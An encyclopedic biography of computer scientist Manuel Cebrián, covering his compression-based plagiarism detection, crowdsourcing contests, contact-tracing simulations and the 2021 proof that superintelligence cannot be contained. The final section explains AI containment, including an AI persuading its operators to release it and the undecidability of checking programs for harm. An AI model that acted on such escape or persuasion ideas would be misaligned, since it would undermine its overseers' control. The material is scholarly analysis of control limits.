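# Manuel Cebrián (1981–2026): from crowdsourcing experiments to the limits of controlling AI

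## Training in Madrid and a career in five countries

Manuel Cebrián Ramos (23 January 1981 – 31 March 2026) was a Spanish computer scientist who studied how crowds, networks and machines behave. He became known for two pieces of work. In 2009 he was on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that won the DARPA Network Challenge, a race to find ten red weather balloons that the Pentagon's research agency had put up across the United States. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that nobody can fully contain a superintelligent AI. Before either project, he took a doctorate in Madrid on measuring information with file compressors. He returned to its central idea in his last research, on language models.

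### Posts and dates

The dates below up to 2011 come from Cebrián's CV. Later dates come from notices by IMDEA Networks, a Madrid research institute where he was a visiting professor three times, and from Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian* (2026), a memorial page where colleagues from most of his workplaces shared memories of him.

- 2003 and 2007: first degree and doctorate in computer science, Autonomous University of Madrid
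- 2007–2008: Brown University, postdoctoral associate
- 2008–2009: Telefónica Research, part of the Spanish telephone company, postdoctoral associate
- 2009–2011: MIT Media Laboratory, postdoctoral associate
- 2011–2012: University of California, San Diego, assistant research scientist; from 2011 also visiting scientist with Facebook's data science team
- 2012 to 2017 or 2018: NICTA in Melbourne, a national research institute for information technology that later became Data61, a unit of the Australian science agency CSIRO
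- about 2018: MIT again
- from about 2019: Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin
- early 2020s: Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, María Zambrano distinguished researcher
- until 2026: Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), senior scientist
- spring 2025: Waseda University, Tokyo, two months as a fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science

The CV lists only the start date of the San Diego post. Andrés Ortega, a friend whose obituary of Cebrián appears on the memorial page, says he spent a year and a half there. Haohui Chen remembers Cebrián interviewing him in 2012 for a job in Melbourne, so Cebrián must have moved there around then.

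The end of his time in Melbourne is harder to date. Andrés Ortega counts five years there, which points to 2017. IMDEA Networks' *Dr. Manuel Cebrián Ramos* still lists Data61 as his home institution in August and September 2018, but the biography in the same entry places him at NICTA, a name already out of use by then, so the Data61 affiliation may also be out of date. Sabine Norfolk, who worked at the Berlin institute, recalls him arriving from MIT around 2019. That puts a second MIT stay somewhere between 2017 and 2019. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* confirms his post at the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin but gives no dates.

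The 2016 preprint of the containment paper lists Cebrián's affiliation as Data61 and his co-author Andrés Abeliuk's as the University of Melbourne. There is no sign that Cebrián ever held a post at Melbourne.

### Measuring information with a compressor

Manuel Alfonseca, later one of Cebrián's co-authors on the containment paper, was the principal adviser for his doctoral thesis, *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification and Evolutionary Computation* (2007). Alfonso Ortega de la Puente was co-adviser. The university gave the thesis its prize for best doctoral dissertation. According to IMDEA Networks' *Dr. Manuel Cebrián, Ramos new Visiting Professor* (2015), the prize was for "pioneering work on plagiarism networks". This is a little misleading, because plagiarism takes up only one section and an appendix of a long thesis. Other chapters deal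 with composing melodies by simulated evolution, recognising translations of the same text, and speeding up the training of small neural networks. About half of the thesis builds on a single method for estimating how much information two files share.

The starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data x. A file with the letters "ab" repeated a million times has a very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A million letters drawn at random have a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the file can produce them. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, since any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on x.

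No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Finding the shortest program would require running all the short candidates to see which ones print x, but some never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of those (this is Alan Turing's halting problem). Researchers therefore estimate K(x) from above by running x through an ordinary compressor, such as the one that makes ZIP files, and using the compressed length C(x).

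Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi used this substitution to build a measure of similarity, the normalised compression distance:

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − m) / M

Here C(xy) is the compressed length of the two files joined end to end, m is the smaller of C(x) and C(y), the compressed lengths of the separate files, and M is the larger. If the files have a lot in common, the compressor can encode much of the second as references to the first, so C(xy) is only slightly larger than the compressed length of one file. Suppose x compresses to 100 units and y to 120. If the joined file compresses to 130, the distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25, and one of the files is probably a copy of the other. If it compresses to 215, the distance is (215 − 100)/120, or about 0.96, and the files have almost nothing in common. With an ideal compressor, identical files would score 0 and files with nothing in common would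 score 1.

The measure is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter. The same formula applies to novels, genomes, melodies and computer programs. But its guarantees assume an ideal compressor, and Cebrián's first contributions, with Alfonseca and Alfonso Ortega, studied how it behaves with real ones.

One problem is file size, because many compressors look for repetitions only within a limited stretch of data. Once a file is longer than that stretch, the compressor can't detect that the second half of a joined file repeats the first. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente measured the error by comparing files with themselves, which should give a distance of 0. In the thesis experiments, the compressor bzip2 gave identical files a distance of 0.2 to 0.3 even when they were small enough, and up to 0.9 when they were not. The practical advice was to check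 that the two files together fit the compressor's limit. A single distance also means little by itself, which matters for detecting plagiarism, because a score of 0.25 could be a disguised copy under one compressor and an exact copy under another.

In *The Normalized Compression Distance Is Resistant to Noise* (2007), Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega turned to the other problem, noise, and modeled how the normalized compression distance (NCD) changes as random errors accumulate in one of the files. Suppose a file of size a compresses to size b. New noise affects only the part that earlier noise has left intact, so the compressed size y grows with the amount of noise x as dy/dx = γ(a − y), which gives y = a − (a − b)e^(−γx). The compressed size rises quickly at first and then levels off at a, where the file is pure noise and cannot be compressed. Putting such curves into the NCD formula gave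 a good fit for texts, mitochondrial DNA, songs and pictures of faces. It also explained why the distance sometimes rises slightly above 1, as others had noticed.

When they added noise to books by six authors and grouped the books by distance, the groupings got worse only slowly. Groupings of DNA, with its four-letter alphabet, got worse faster. "Resistant" is perhaps a strong word, because they judged the groupings by eye and left a quantitative demonstration for later work.

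### Catching copied homework

The thesis is remembered for AC (short for *Anti-Copias*), a program for spotting copied answers to programming assignments. Cebrián built it with Manuel Freire and Emilio del Rosal, fellow researchers at the university. A class of 100 students makes about 5,000 pairs of submissions, far too many for a lecturer to compare by hand. Their paper *Uncovering Plagiarism Networks* describes how AC strips out irrelevant files, computes a distance for every pair, by NCD or another method the lecturer chooses, and draws the results as graphs and histograms. A person still has to check the suspicious pairs, since two programs can also be alike because the lecturer handed out part of the code.

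AC looks for a distance that stands out from the others. Suppose Bob copies Alice's program and then alters it to hide the copying. His changes increase his distance from Alice, but unless he is careful, they also introduce constructions that no one else in the class has used. These increase his distance from everyone else too, so Alice remains abnormally close. AC therefore compares each distance with the same student's other distances. It can also suggest a cut-off, based on the observation that distances in an honest class roughly follow a normal distribution, which a few cases of copying distort at the low end.

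Such a tool is hard to test on real students' work, because nobody knows for certain who copied. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega therefore generated artificial submissions. In *Automatic Generation of Benchmarks for Plagiarism Detection Tools using Grammatical Evolution*, they used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs in the language APL2 that approximate a simple mathematical function, such as x² or cos(log x). For each of four functions, they produced 30 programs independently, from different random seeds, and then derived 14 copies from them. Six of the copies were each made by changing and adding to a single original, and the other eight each mixed two originals. This produced four simulated classes of 44 submissions, in which it was known which programs were copies and which originals they came from.

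They deliberately stopped the evolution before the programs became very good, so that the code still contained plenty of mistakes and useless lines. Experienced graders look for shared flaws of this kind because they are hard to explain innocently, whereas two able students may well arrive at the same best solution independently.

On the x² class, AC picked out 13 of the 14 copies at a distance threshold of 0.02, with a couple of false alarms. This result came not from NCD but from another of AC's measures, which looks for long and rare strings that two programs share. The NCD result, on the class for log(x³), is more mixed than Cebrián and colleagues describe. The five closest pairs all involved real copying, with distances below 0.025, and then the distance jumped to about 0.14. Going by the programs' labels, nine of the fifteen closest pairs are genuine and six are coincidences, although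 the paper reports no innocent pairs among them. The six are originals 15 and 25, which the algorithm had written independently, and five pairs that connect relatives of one with relatives of the other. The measure put the clearest cases first, which is most of what a grader needs, but after the jump the order was no longer a safe guide.

The three returned to the problem in a journal article, *Towards the Validation of Plagiarism Detection Tools by Means of Grammar Evolution* (2009). Freire and colleagues concede that evolutionary operators miss many of the subtleties of copying by real students. Their evidence from real classrooms is informal. From 2006, more than ten lecturers at the university used AC in more than fifteen courses and confirmed dozens of cases. Eleven lecturers answered a survey, eight of whom had used the program. Five of the eight saw detected plagiarism fall sharply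 after the first semester, perhaps because students were deterred or because they got better at hiding it. One respondent remarked that students "have learned to plagiarize better", and four suspected that AC was missing cases.

### From files to people

Cebrián spent the year after his doctorate at Brown University, still working partly on the same subject. A November 2007 paper he co-authored, *Contextual Information Retrieval based on Algorithmic Information Theory and Statistical Outlier Detection*, lists him at both Brown and Madrid. It applies NCD and outlier statistics, the two ideas behind AC, to document search. The people he met at Brown may have mattered as much as the research. His CV lists Pascal Van Hentenryck of Brown among his collaborators, and a former NICTA colleague recalls on the memorial page that Van Hentenryck later recruited him there.

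Cebrián changed subject at Telefónica in 2008, when he began to work on the phone records of millions of customers, which showed who called whom, when, and from near which mast. The physicist Albert-László Barabási, a leading figure in the study of networks, met him in Madrid that year. In a 2011 letter of recommendation, Barabási described him as head of Telefónica's social network research team, a more senior role than the "postdoctoral associate" listed on his CV, and credited him with persuading a sceptical management that the work had both scientific and business value. Such letters are meant to flatter, but the work did lead to at least one patent, registered in December 2009, on inferring telephone users' interests automatically. The work also led to his next job, when Nuria Oliver of Telefónica recommended him to Alex Pentland, her former supervisor at MIT, who hired him as a postdoctoral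 researcher.

By then he was working in computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large digital records, online experiments and simulation. In the research statement attached to his CV, he compared its arrival to the adoption of scientific sampling in the social sciences some sixty years earlier. He also acknowledged that phone records give a skewed picture of a society until somebody checks them against surveys, because phone companies do not collect them for research and phone use varies with age and subculture.

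Cebrián saw more continuity between the two halves of his career than his publications suggest. In IMDEA Networks' 2015 interview, *I believe that my childish passion for finding the best narratives*, he said that Alfonseca had trained him to understand how seemingly random systems, such as evolution or neural networks, produce highly ordered results, "like an elephant or Velazquez's Maids of Honor". He then treated social networks as another such system, and asked how they organise themselves and search for information.

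In the same interview, he traced his decision to become a scientist to his boyhood, when he wanted to be the next H. P. Lovecraft. He read his mystery tales aloud in class and to his parents over dinner, and told ghost stories to his friends by candlelight. Gradually he noticed that the stories that gripped people most in the newspapers and on television were scientific ones, such as the Big Bang or the spread of AIDS. "I wanted to discover things to have the best mystery reveal!" he said.

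## Crowds, balloons and social data, 2009–2020

On 5 December 2009, for its Network Challenge, DARPA moored ten eight-foot balloons at secret locations around the continental United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the problem impossible to solve by conventional intelligence methods, and DARPA was ready to wait up to a week for a winner. Cebrián's team at MIT found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

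The contest tested social mobilisation, which means recruiting many people through their social ties to carry out a task, often under time pressure. In *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, the team's analysis of its own win, Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) argue that news of such a task has to spread fast, and that people need a reason both to do it and to pass it on. Rewarding only the finders discourages people from spreading the news, because anyone they tell may win the prize instead of them.

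### The reward scheme

The team's answer was a recursive incentive mechanism, a reward scheme that pays the finder and, in halving amounts, everyone in the chain of recruiters leading to the finder. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon. Everyone who signed up got a personal link to send to others, so the team knew who had recruited whom. The finder of a balloon received $2,000, the finder's recruiter $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on. In a chain of r people with the finder at the end, the person at position k received

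4,000 / 2^(r−k+1) dollars.

The payments can never exceed the budget, because $2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + … over r people adds up to $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r), which is always less than $4,000. A chain of three people, for example, costs $3,500. The team promised to give whatever was left to charity.

If each new person searches places nobody else would have covered, recruiting a friend costs you nothing and adds half as much to your expected reward as your own search does.

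The case is harder when everyone searches the same ground, because each newcomer lowers the others' chances. Suppose three people are sure to find a balloon between them, each with the same chance, and two of them could each recruit one friend. If neither does, each can expect $2,000/3, or about $667. If only one does, there are four searchers, and the recruiter can expect ($2,000 + $1,000)/4 = $750, while the other can expect only $500. If both recruit, each can expect $3,000/5 = $600. So each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it works in the organiser's favour.

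Pickard and colleagues extend the argument to large groups. Suppose someone could bring in m people, directly or through others, while k people (including the recruiter) are searching anyway. In units of the finder's share, the recruiter's expected reward is 1/k for keeping quiet and (1 + S)/(k + m) for recruiting, where S counts a half for each direct recruit, a quarter for each of their recruits, and so on. Recruiting is therefore better when k is greater than m/S. Even in the worst case, where the recruits form a single line, k need only be slightly larger than m. So if no one's tree of recruits includes more than half the population, nobody gains by holding back while everyone else recruits.

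Participants could cheat the scheme by inventing recruits. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, and Bob finds a balloon. If Bob reports it honestly, he gets $2,000 and Alice gets $1,000. But Bob can invent a recruit, Carl, and report the balloon in Carl's name. "Carl" then gets $2,000 and Bob $1,000, so Bob collects $3,000 in total, and Alice's share falls to $500. With a second invented recruit, Bob would get $3,500 and Alice $250, and with enough of them he could take nearly the whole $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this in their data, perhaps because the contest ended before people noticed the opportunity. A scheme that ran for months would need a way to check identities.

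### What the recruitment data show

In the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up, the team recruited almost 4,400 people. They formed 845 recruitment trees, the largest with 602 people and the deepest with 14 levels. Pickard and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment that rewarded people for recommending a newsletter. Its largest cascade reached 146 people over three months.

Members of the MIT network each recruited 0.93 others on average, or 0.80 counting people who joined alone and recruited nobody. In an epidemic, a rate below one means the outbreak shrinks with each generation and dies out. At a rate of 0.80, a hundred starters bring in 80 people, who bring in 64, and recruitment ends with about 500 people in total. The final size then depends heavily on how many people start and how well connected they are.

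But the measured figure had to be below one. Everyone in a finished set of trees has exactly one recruiter, except the starters, who have none, so there are always fewer recruits than people. A rate of 0.80 corresponds to an average tree size of about five people. The MIT trees therefore grew larger on average than those in the newsletter experiment, where the rate was 0.26. The rate is not enough to tell whether recruitment was already dying out or the end of the contest cut it short.

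Rutherford, Cebrián, Rahwan and others examined the reliability of such searches in *Limits of Social Mobilization* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2013). They simulated the balloon hunt many times and found that the MIT result was only just possible without help from the mass media. It required highly connected people who were willing to recruit in distant places, because recruitment otherwise tended to get trapped in densely populated areas. Even under favourable conditions, the search often failed. In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, a 2020 retrospective on the contest, Rutherford, Cebrián and colleagues draw the practical lesson that the choice of the first recruits matters most when recruitment chains die out.

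It is also unclear how much the rewards contributed to the win. A team from Georgia Tech promised all its winnings to charity, gathered only about 1,400 people and still found nine balloons. The recursive scheme probably brought in more people, but with one contest and no control group, nobody can separate its effect from that of publicity, MIT's name or luck.

Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, tried a similar scheme on Climate CoLab, an MIT website where people submit proposals for dealing with climate change. More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link, but only 351 became new members, and only 42 of those were referred by someone not already connected with the site. About 16% of the recruits submitted proposals, compared with 1.6% of other members, and one of the 42 won the $10,000 grand prize. However, the experiment had no comparison group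 with ordinary, one-step referral rewards, and it offers little evidence of long referral chains.

### Who led the team

Cebrián's CV and a UC San Diego release say he led the balloon team, while Federal News Network says only that he was on it. The paper by Pickard and colleagues, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2011, names no leader. Its seven authors are Galen Pickard, Iyad Rahwan, Wei Pan, Cebrián, Riley Crane, Anmol Madan and Alex Pentland, the head of the laboratory and corresponding author. The 2020 retrospective, which Cebrián co-wrote, uses the safer description, "member of the MIT team".

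Rahwan, a computer scientist at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi who was also affiliated with MIT, became Cebrián's most important collaborator. They worked together on the next two contests and later at the Max Planck institute in Berlin.

### Sabotage

False reports had been a problem even in the balloon hunt, where they wasted time but did not damage the true ones. People sent in fabricated photographs, some showing accomplices dressed as DARPA officials. The team caught these by inspecting the pictures and checking whether the sender's IP address matched the claimed location.

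In DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, it was much easier to do damage. The agency published images of five documents that it had shredded into more than 10,000 pieces, and offered $50,000 to the first team that could reassemble them and answer questions about their contents. Cebrián joined a group of San Diego students, who put the pieces on a shared online canvas where anyone could drag them into place. In *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge shows why we can't have nice things*, he describes his own role as "to be very enthusiastic" and to let the others do the difficult work. (The same article has him dividing his time between MIT and the University of Melbourne, the one hint of a post there.)

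The team again offered recursive rewards. If it won, each correctly placed piece would earn its finder a dollar, the finder's recruiter 50 cents and the next recruiter 25 cents. According to Federal News Network, 3,500 people joined within a week. Rahwan recalls in Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (2014) that the team completed three documents in five days and stood third among 9,000 competitors.

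Then saboteurs got in and began pulling the puzzles apart. In *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*, Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014) used the platform's records to examine the common belief that a large enough crowd filters out mistakes and malicious behaviour by itself. They separated attacking moves from ordinary ones, and timed each attack and the repairs. One attack came in two bursts totalling 19 minutes, and the crowd spent the 54 minutes between them recovering. The team never finished the remaining two documents and came sixth. The winner was a small group that combined image-matching software with human checking.

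The sabotage was probably not the only reason for the defeat, and the retrospective attributes the loss to it only in part. But it exposed a weakness in the design, because anyone can move a hundred pieces out of place in a few minutes, while fitting one piece takes patient searching. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), a game-theory paper that Cebrián co-wrote, concludes more generally that rivals have a strong incentive to attack when an attack can do a lot of damage, so open contests suit tasks where an intruder can do little harm.

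The US State Department sponsored the Tag Challenge of 31 March 2012, in which the targets could move. They were five volunteers playing jewel thieves in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. Contestants competed for a $5,000 prize and had a mug shot of each thief and about twelve hours to photograph them. Rahwan and Cebrián's team won by finding three of the five. No team found them all, according to Popular Science. The team had simplified its rewards to $500 for a photograph and $100 for the photographer's recruiter, with a dollar for each of the first 2,000 recruits, and had sought coverage in mainstream media as well as online. Opponents again attacked its website, and impersonated it on social media.

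The team's analysis, *Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt* (2013), estimated that about one in three messages at the most urgent stage went to people in a relevant place. People seem to have thought about whom to tell even under time pressure. The estimate comes from fitting a model of recruitment, so its accuracy depends on how well that model describes what happened.

### Damage and disease

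In Melbourne, Cebrián also studied what could be learned from the messages people were already posting online. The best-known result is *Rapid Assessment of Disaster Damage Using Social Media Activity* (2016), written with Yury Kryvasheyeu, Haohui Chen and four others. They compared Twitter messages from 50 metropolitan areas before, during and after Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in October 2012. The closer a city was to the storm's path, the more its residents posted about the storm. Within the affected region, places with more messages per head also suffered more economic damage per head. The pattern held for other disasters.

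Such a map could help relief agencies before surveyors and insurers have finished assessing the damage. But it relies on a correlation, and places where few people use Twitter, or where the storm has cut off power and phones, may look less damaged than they are. CSIRO's *Publications* notes that the dataset is public, so others can check it.

In *Epidemic Contact Tracing via Communication Traces*, Farrahi, Emonet and Cebrian (2014) returned to data from Pentland's laboratory to ask whether health officials could use phone records to work out who might have infected whom. Over nine months, the phones of 72 students in one dormitory had recorded almost two million Bluetooth contacts, which show that two phones were close together, along with about 11,000 calls and 9,400 text messages. Students often spent time near people they never phoned, and only 8.55% of the pairs linked by either proximity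 or phone communication were linked by both.

Farrahi and colleagues then simulated an epidemic in which the disease spread through physical contacts but tracers could see only phone links. The tracers found infected people through random checks or links to people already traced, and anyone they found stopped infecting others. Most simulations had 1,000 people with ten contacts each. At an overlap of 8%, the phone links included only about one and a half of each person's ten physical contacts, and the other links were false.

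Even at such a low overlap, adding intensive contact tracing to random checks cut the peak number of people ill at once from about 300 to below 45. But the total number of people who caught the disease hardly changed. It fell substantially only when the two networks shared more than half of their links.

Another experiment in the paper explains much of the benefit. When the tracers had a fixed budget, using a small share of it for contact tracing helped, but using much more made things worse. At low overlap, therefore, tracing worked mainly because the tracers did more work as cases rose, and much less because the phone records led them to the right people. Bluetooth tracing did better on the students' data, but those simulations used the same records to spread the disease and to trace it, which gave the tracers perfect knowledge.

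### Was it the first?

Cebrián later described himself as part of a team that demonstrated the effectiveness of digital contact tracing for the first time. This claim is too strong, because the study simulated its epidemics and had predecessors. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps based on the COVID-19 experience* names FluPhone, a Cambridge University app that used Bluetooth to estimate contacts and asked users about flu symptoms, as one of the first attempts in the area. The study's mathematical model came from a 2002 paper by Ramón Huerta and Lev Tsimring. Medical Xpress' *Digital contact tracing might be our best shot* (2020) more carefully calls the study "one of the first".

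Evidence from an app in use came later. Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues (2021), in *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing*, tested Spain's Radar COVID app on the island of La Gomera in the summer of 2020. Queen Mary University of London's *Study provides first real-world evidence of Covid-19 contact tracing app effectiveness* describes the results as the first such evidence, although the infections in that experiment were also simulated. Cebrián and his co-authors can fairly claim an early test, on real phone data, of when tracing might work.

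In *The past, present and future of digital contact tracing* (2021), Cebrián recalls that a conference gave the study a "brutal rejection" in 2012 and that few people noticed it when it came out. But on 7 March 2020, a technical executive in Singapore's government emailed Kate Farrahi to say that the paper had inspired the contact-tracing app they were building. Other governments and donors soon asked for advice, and the three researchers urged caution, because tracing had stopped an epidemic in only a small share of their simulations.

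By the end of that year he was more doubtful. His newer simulations suggested that tracing could stop COVID-19 only if officials tested at least 10% of the population every day, giving priority to the most likely cases, and there were no superspreading events. He also saw a problem with incentives, which his crowdsourcing work had taught him to look for. The balloon scheme paid everyone in the chain, whereas a tracing app asks users to stay at home and perhaps lose wages, mostly for other people's benefit. He admitted that his doubts had begun to resemble those of the reviewers who had rejected the paper in 2012.

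### Ten years after the balloons

Rutherford and colleagues' 2020 retrospective draws an unexpected lesson from each of ten public challenges held between 2009 and 2018. The lesson from the balloon hunt is that misinformation is inevitable, and the lesson from the Shredder Challenge is that sabotage has "asymmetric power". Other contests ran into privacy worries or turned out to need the mass media. The organisers had treated these problems as a nuisance at the time. By 2020, when misinformation had become a major political issue, Cebrián and his co-authors thought these problems were the most useful thing the contests had produced.

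They added a simulation of FiftyNifty, a 2017 challenge that tried to get voters in all 50 states to contact their representatives. Simulated recruitment followed real patterns of Facebook friendship between counties, and a polarisation setting lowered the chance that someone would recruit a supporter of the other party. Success fell as polarisation rose, which follows almost directly from that assumption. A more informative result was that campaigns did better when they started in states whose friendships were spread evenly across the country, whatever those states' politics. Alaska was the best starting point and Delaware the worst.

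At the end of the paper, Rutherford and colleagues propose a decade of open challenges in which anyone can try to push deployed AI systems to their limits. Drug companies do most of their testing before release, because a trial can reveal most of what a drug will do. Software companies also test after release, for instance by paying outsiders to find security flaws, because a program's behaviour depends on its users. The researchers expect this to be even more true of AI systems, whose effects depend on how whole populations use them. They want a respected public body to sponsor each challenge, entry to be easy, and the organisers to publish what went wrong even if nobody completes the task.

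They expect critics to call this reckless experimentation on society. They reply that technology companies already experiment on society when they release products worldwide after closed tests with small groups, and that a public challenge at least lets everyone see the results. This is a fair point about openness, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An attack on an AI system that people rely on could hurt bystanders, whereas the saboteurs of 2011 ruined a puzzle. The proposal has no rule for when to stop a challenge that has begun to hurt people.

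## Machine behaviour and the argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

In the second half of the 2010s, Cebrián turned to AI, again with Iyad Rahwan. One project began before he returned to MIT, since its 2017 preprint lists him at Data61 in Australia. Until then, AI's best-known successes had been victories over people at chess, Go or poker. In the published version, *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked instead for an algorithm that could cooperate with a stranger whose interests partly conflict with its own.

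"Cooperating with machines" first compared 25 existing algorithms on repeated two-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Only S++ came first or second on all six measures at every length of game. S++ has a set of ready-made strategies. It sets aside those that can't reach its current target payoff, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and then moves the target towards what it earned. With human partners, however, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, about as often as people did with each other.

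Crandall and colleagues then gave S++ the ability to send and respond to short messages from a fixed list, and called the result S#. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three different games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# playing each other did best, because people sometimes broke their promises or abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working, and S# rarely did. The evidence from human players covers only five games, all with two players and perfect information.

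### Studying machines as one studies animals

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrián and colleagues proposed a field that would study AI systems by observing what they do, alone and among people, as researchers study animals or humans. The article appeared in *Nature* with 23 authors and lists Rahwan, Cebrián and Nick Obradovich as equal contributors. Engineers usually test whether a system does its intended job, and Rahwan and colleagues wanted behavioural scientists to study what else it does, using randomised experiments and population statistics. Companies often keep their code secret, and even someone who has the code may be unable to predict how the system will act once it meets other machines and people.

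"Machine behaviour" borrows its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, who explained animal behaviour by asking about its mechanism, development, function and evolution. If a driverless car overtakes aggressively, the mechanism is the software and sensors that trigger the manoeuvre, and the development is the training and updates that produced the behaviour. The function is the benefit the behaviour brings, such as satisfying buyers who like to arrive early, and the evolution is the history of earlier designs that engineers reused. Researchers can ask each question about one machine, about many machines interacting (as when trading algorithms cause a sudden market crash), or about machines and people together. The article reports no new experiment, and much of the research it cites already existed under other names.

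In April 2019, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin announced Rahwan's appointment and his new Center for Humans and Machines in *New Director* (2019). Cebrián led the centre's Digital Mobilization Group, which continued his earlier work. The group studied how digital technology has advanced crowdsourced social mobilisation, according to the institute's *Concluded Research Areas*. The institute's *Manuel Cebrian appointed to "Future of Work" working group* (2021) reports that the Spanish government nominated him as an expert to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an initiative of 15 countries.

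### The containment paper

By then Cebrián was better known for his work on controlling superintelligence. He and five co-authors had posted a paper on the subject in 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published an expanded version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in January 2021. Manuel Alfonseca, his former thesis adviser, is the first author and Cebrián the second, followed by Antonio Fernández Anta, Lorenzo Coviello, Andrés Abeliuk and Rahwan. There is no breakdown of their contributions, so all six share credit for the proof.

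Superintelligence here means a hypothetical agent far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had divided proposals for controlling such an agent into those that limit what it can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, and those that shape its goals. Both have known weaknesses. For example, a completely isolated machine is useless, but one that can talk to its operators may persuade them to let it out.

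Alfonseca and colleagues considered a best case in which somebody has defined harm precisely enough to program it, and experts can safely examine the AI before releasing it. They define containment as a control strategy that stops a program when it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. Containment must let harmless programs run, because otherwise never running any program would count.

### Why a perfect harm-checker is impossible

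The proof relies on Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in finite time for every program and input. Its undecidability also makes Kolmogorov complexity impossible to compute exactly.

To see why, suppose a program D always answered correctly. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code. G then loops forever if D answers "halts", and stops if D answers "runs forever". If we run G on its own code, it does the opposite of whatever D answered about it. D is therefore wrong about G, so no such D can exist.

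Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over from halting to harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, and a checker that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful would also solve the halting problem.
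5. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a more concrete example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he wrote in November 2026. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture just by examining a few lines of code.

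### From all programs to one machine

The proof is sound, but it concerns all possible programs, and a superintelligence would be one particular program. A question that no procedure can answer for every program may be easy to answer for some of them. To apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. The program T and its input I could then be part of the machine's input, and predicting the machine's actions would be as hard as the halting problem.

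The argument depends heavily on this assumption, but the assumption isn't quite enough. A program could simulate, in isolation, whatever T and I it receives, and print "done" if the simulation ends. It would be harmless on every input, because nothing connects the simulation to a harmful act. For the proof to apply, the machine must also be free to act harmfully depending on the result of an arbitrary computation. Whether a superintelligence would have to be like that is an engineering question that computability theory can't answer.

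Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. They apply this to the property "display superintelligence" and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. However, they state the theorem for any property that some programs have and others lack, which is too broad, because an algorithm can check whether a Turing machine has a given number of states.

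Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence also depends on how a machine gets its answers, while Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, few people would have called it intelligent, however good the answers were. He argues that containment also depends on more than output, because a machine could write a secret into its memory and then erase it, exposing it to anyone watching without outputting it. He concludes that neither intelligence nor containment has been shown to be undecidable, though he suspects that containment is.

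Fox is right about the result on intelligence, which the paper bases on Rice's theorem alone. His objection is weaker against the result on harm, because the HaltHarm proof doesn't need the theorem. That proof works for any definition of harm under which running T in isolation is harmless.

### Busy beavers and small errors

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard such questions get in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, leaving the most symbols possible for a machine with its number of states. When the paper came out, mathematicians had confirmed busy beavers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine anyone had found halted after 47,176,870 steps, but no one had been able to prove that about 40 other five-state machines never halt.

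Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled that case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proving that no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Their proof, which they checked with the software Coq, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The result is consistent with the superintelligence paper, which notes that undecidability leaves room for an answer at any given size, as long as the methods keep getting more complex as the machines grow. It also shows how far people can get with particular programs when no general method exists. The six-state case may be harder to settle, since the record-holder at the time of the superintelligence paper ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

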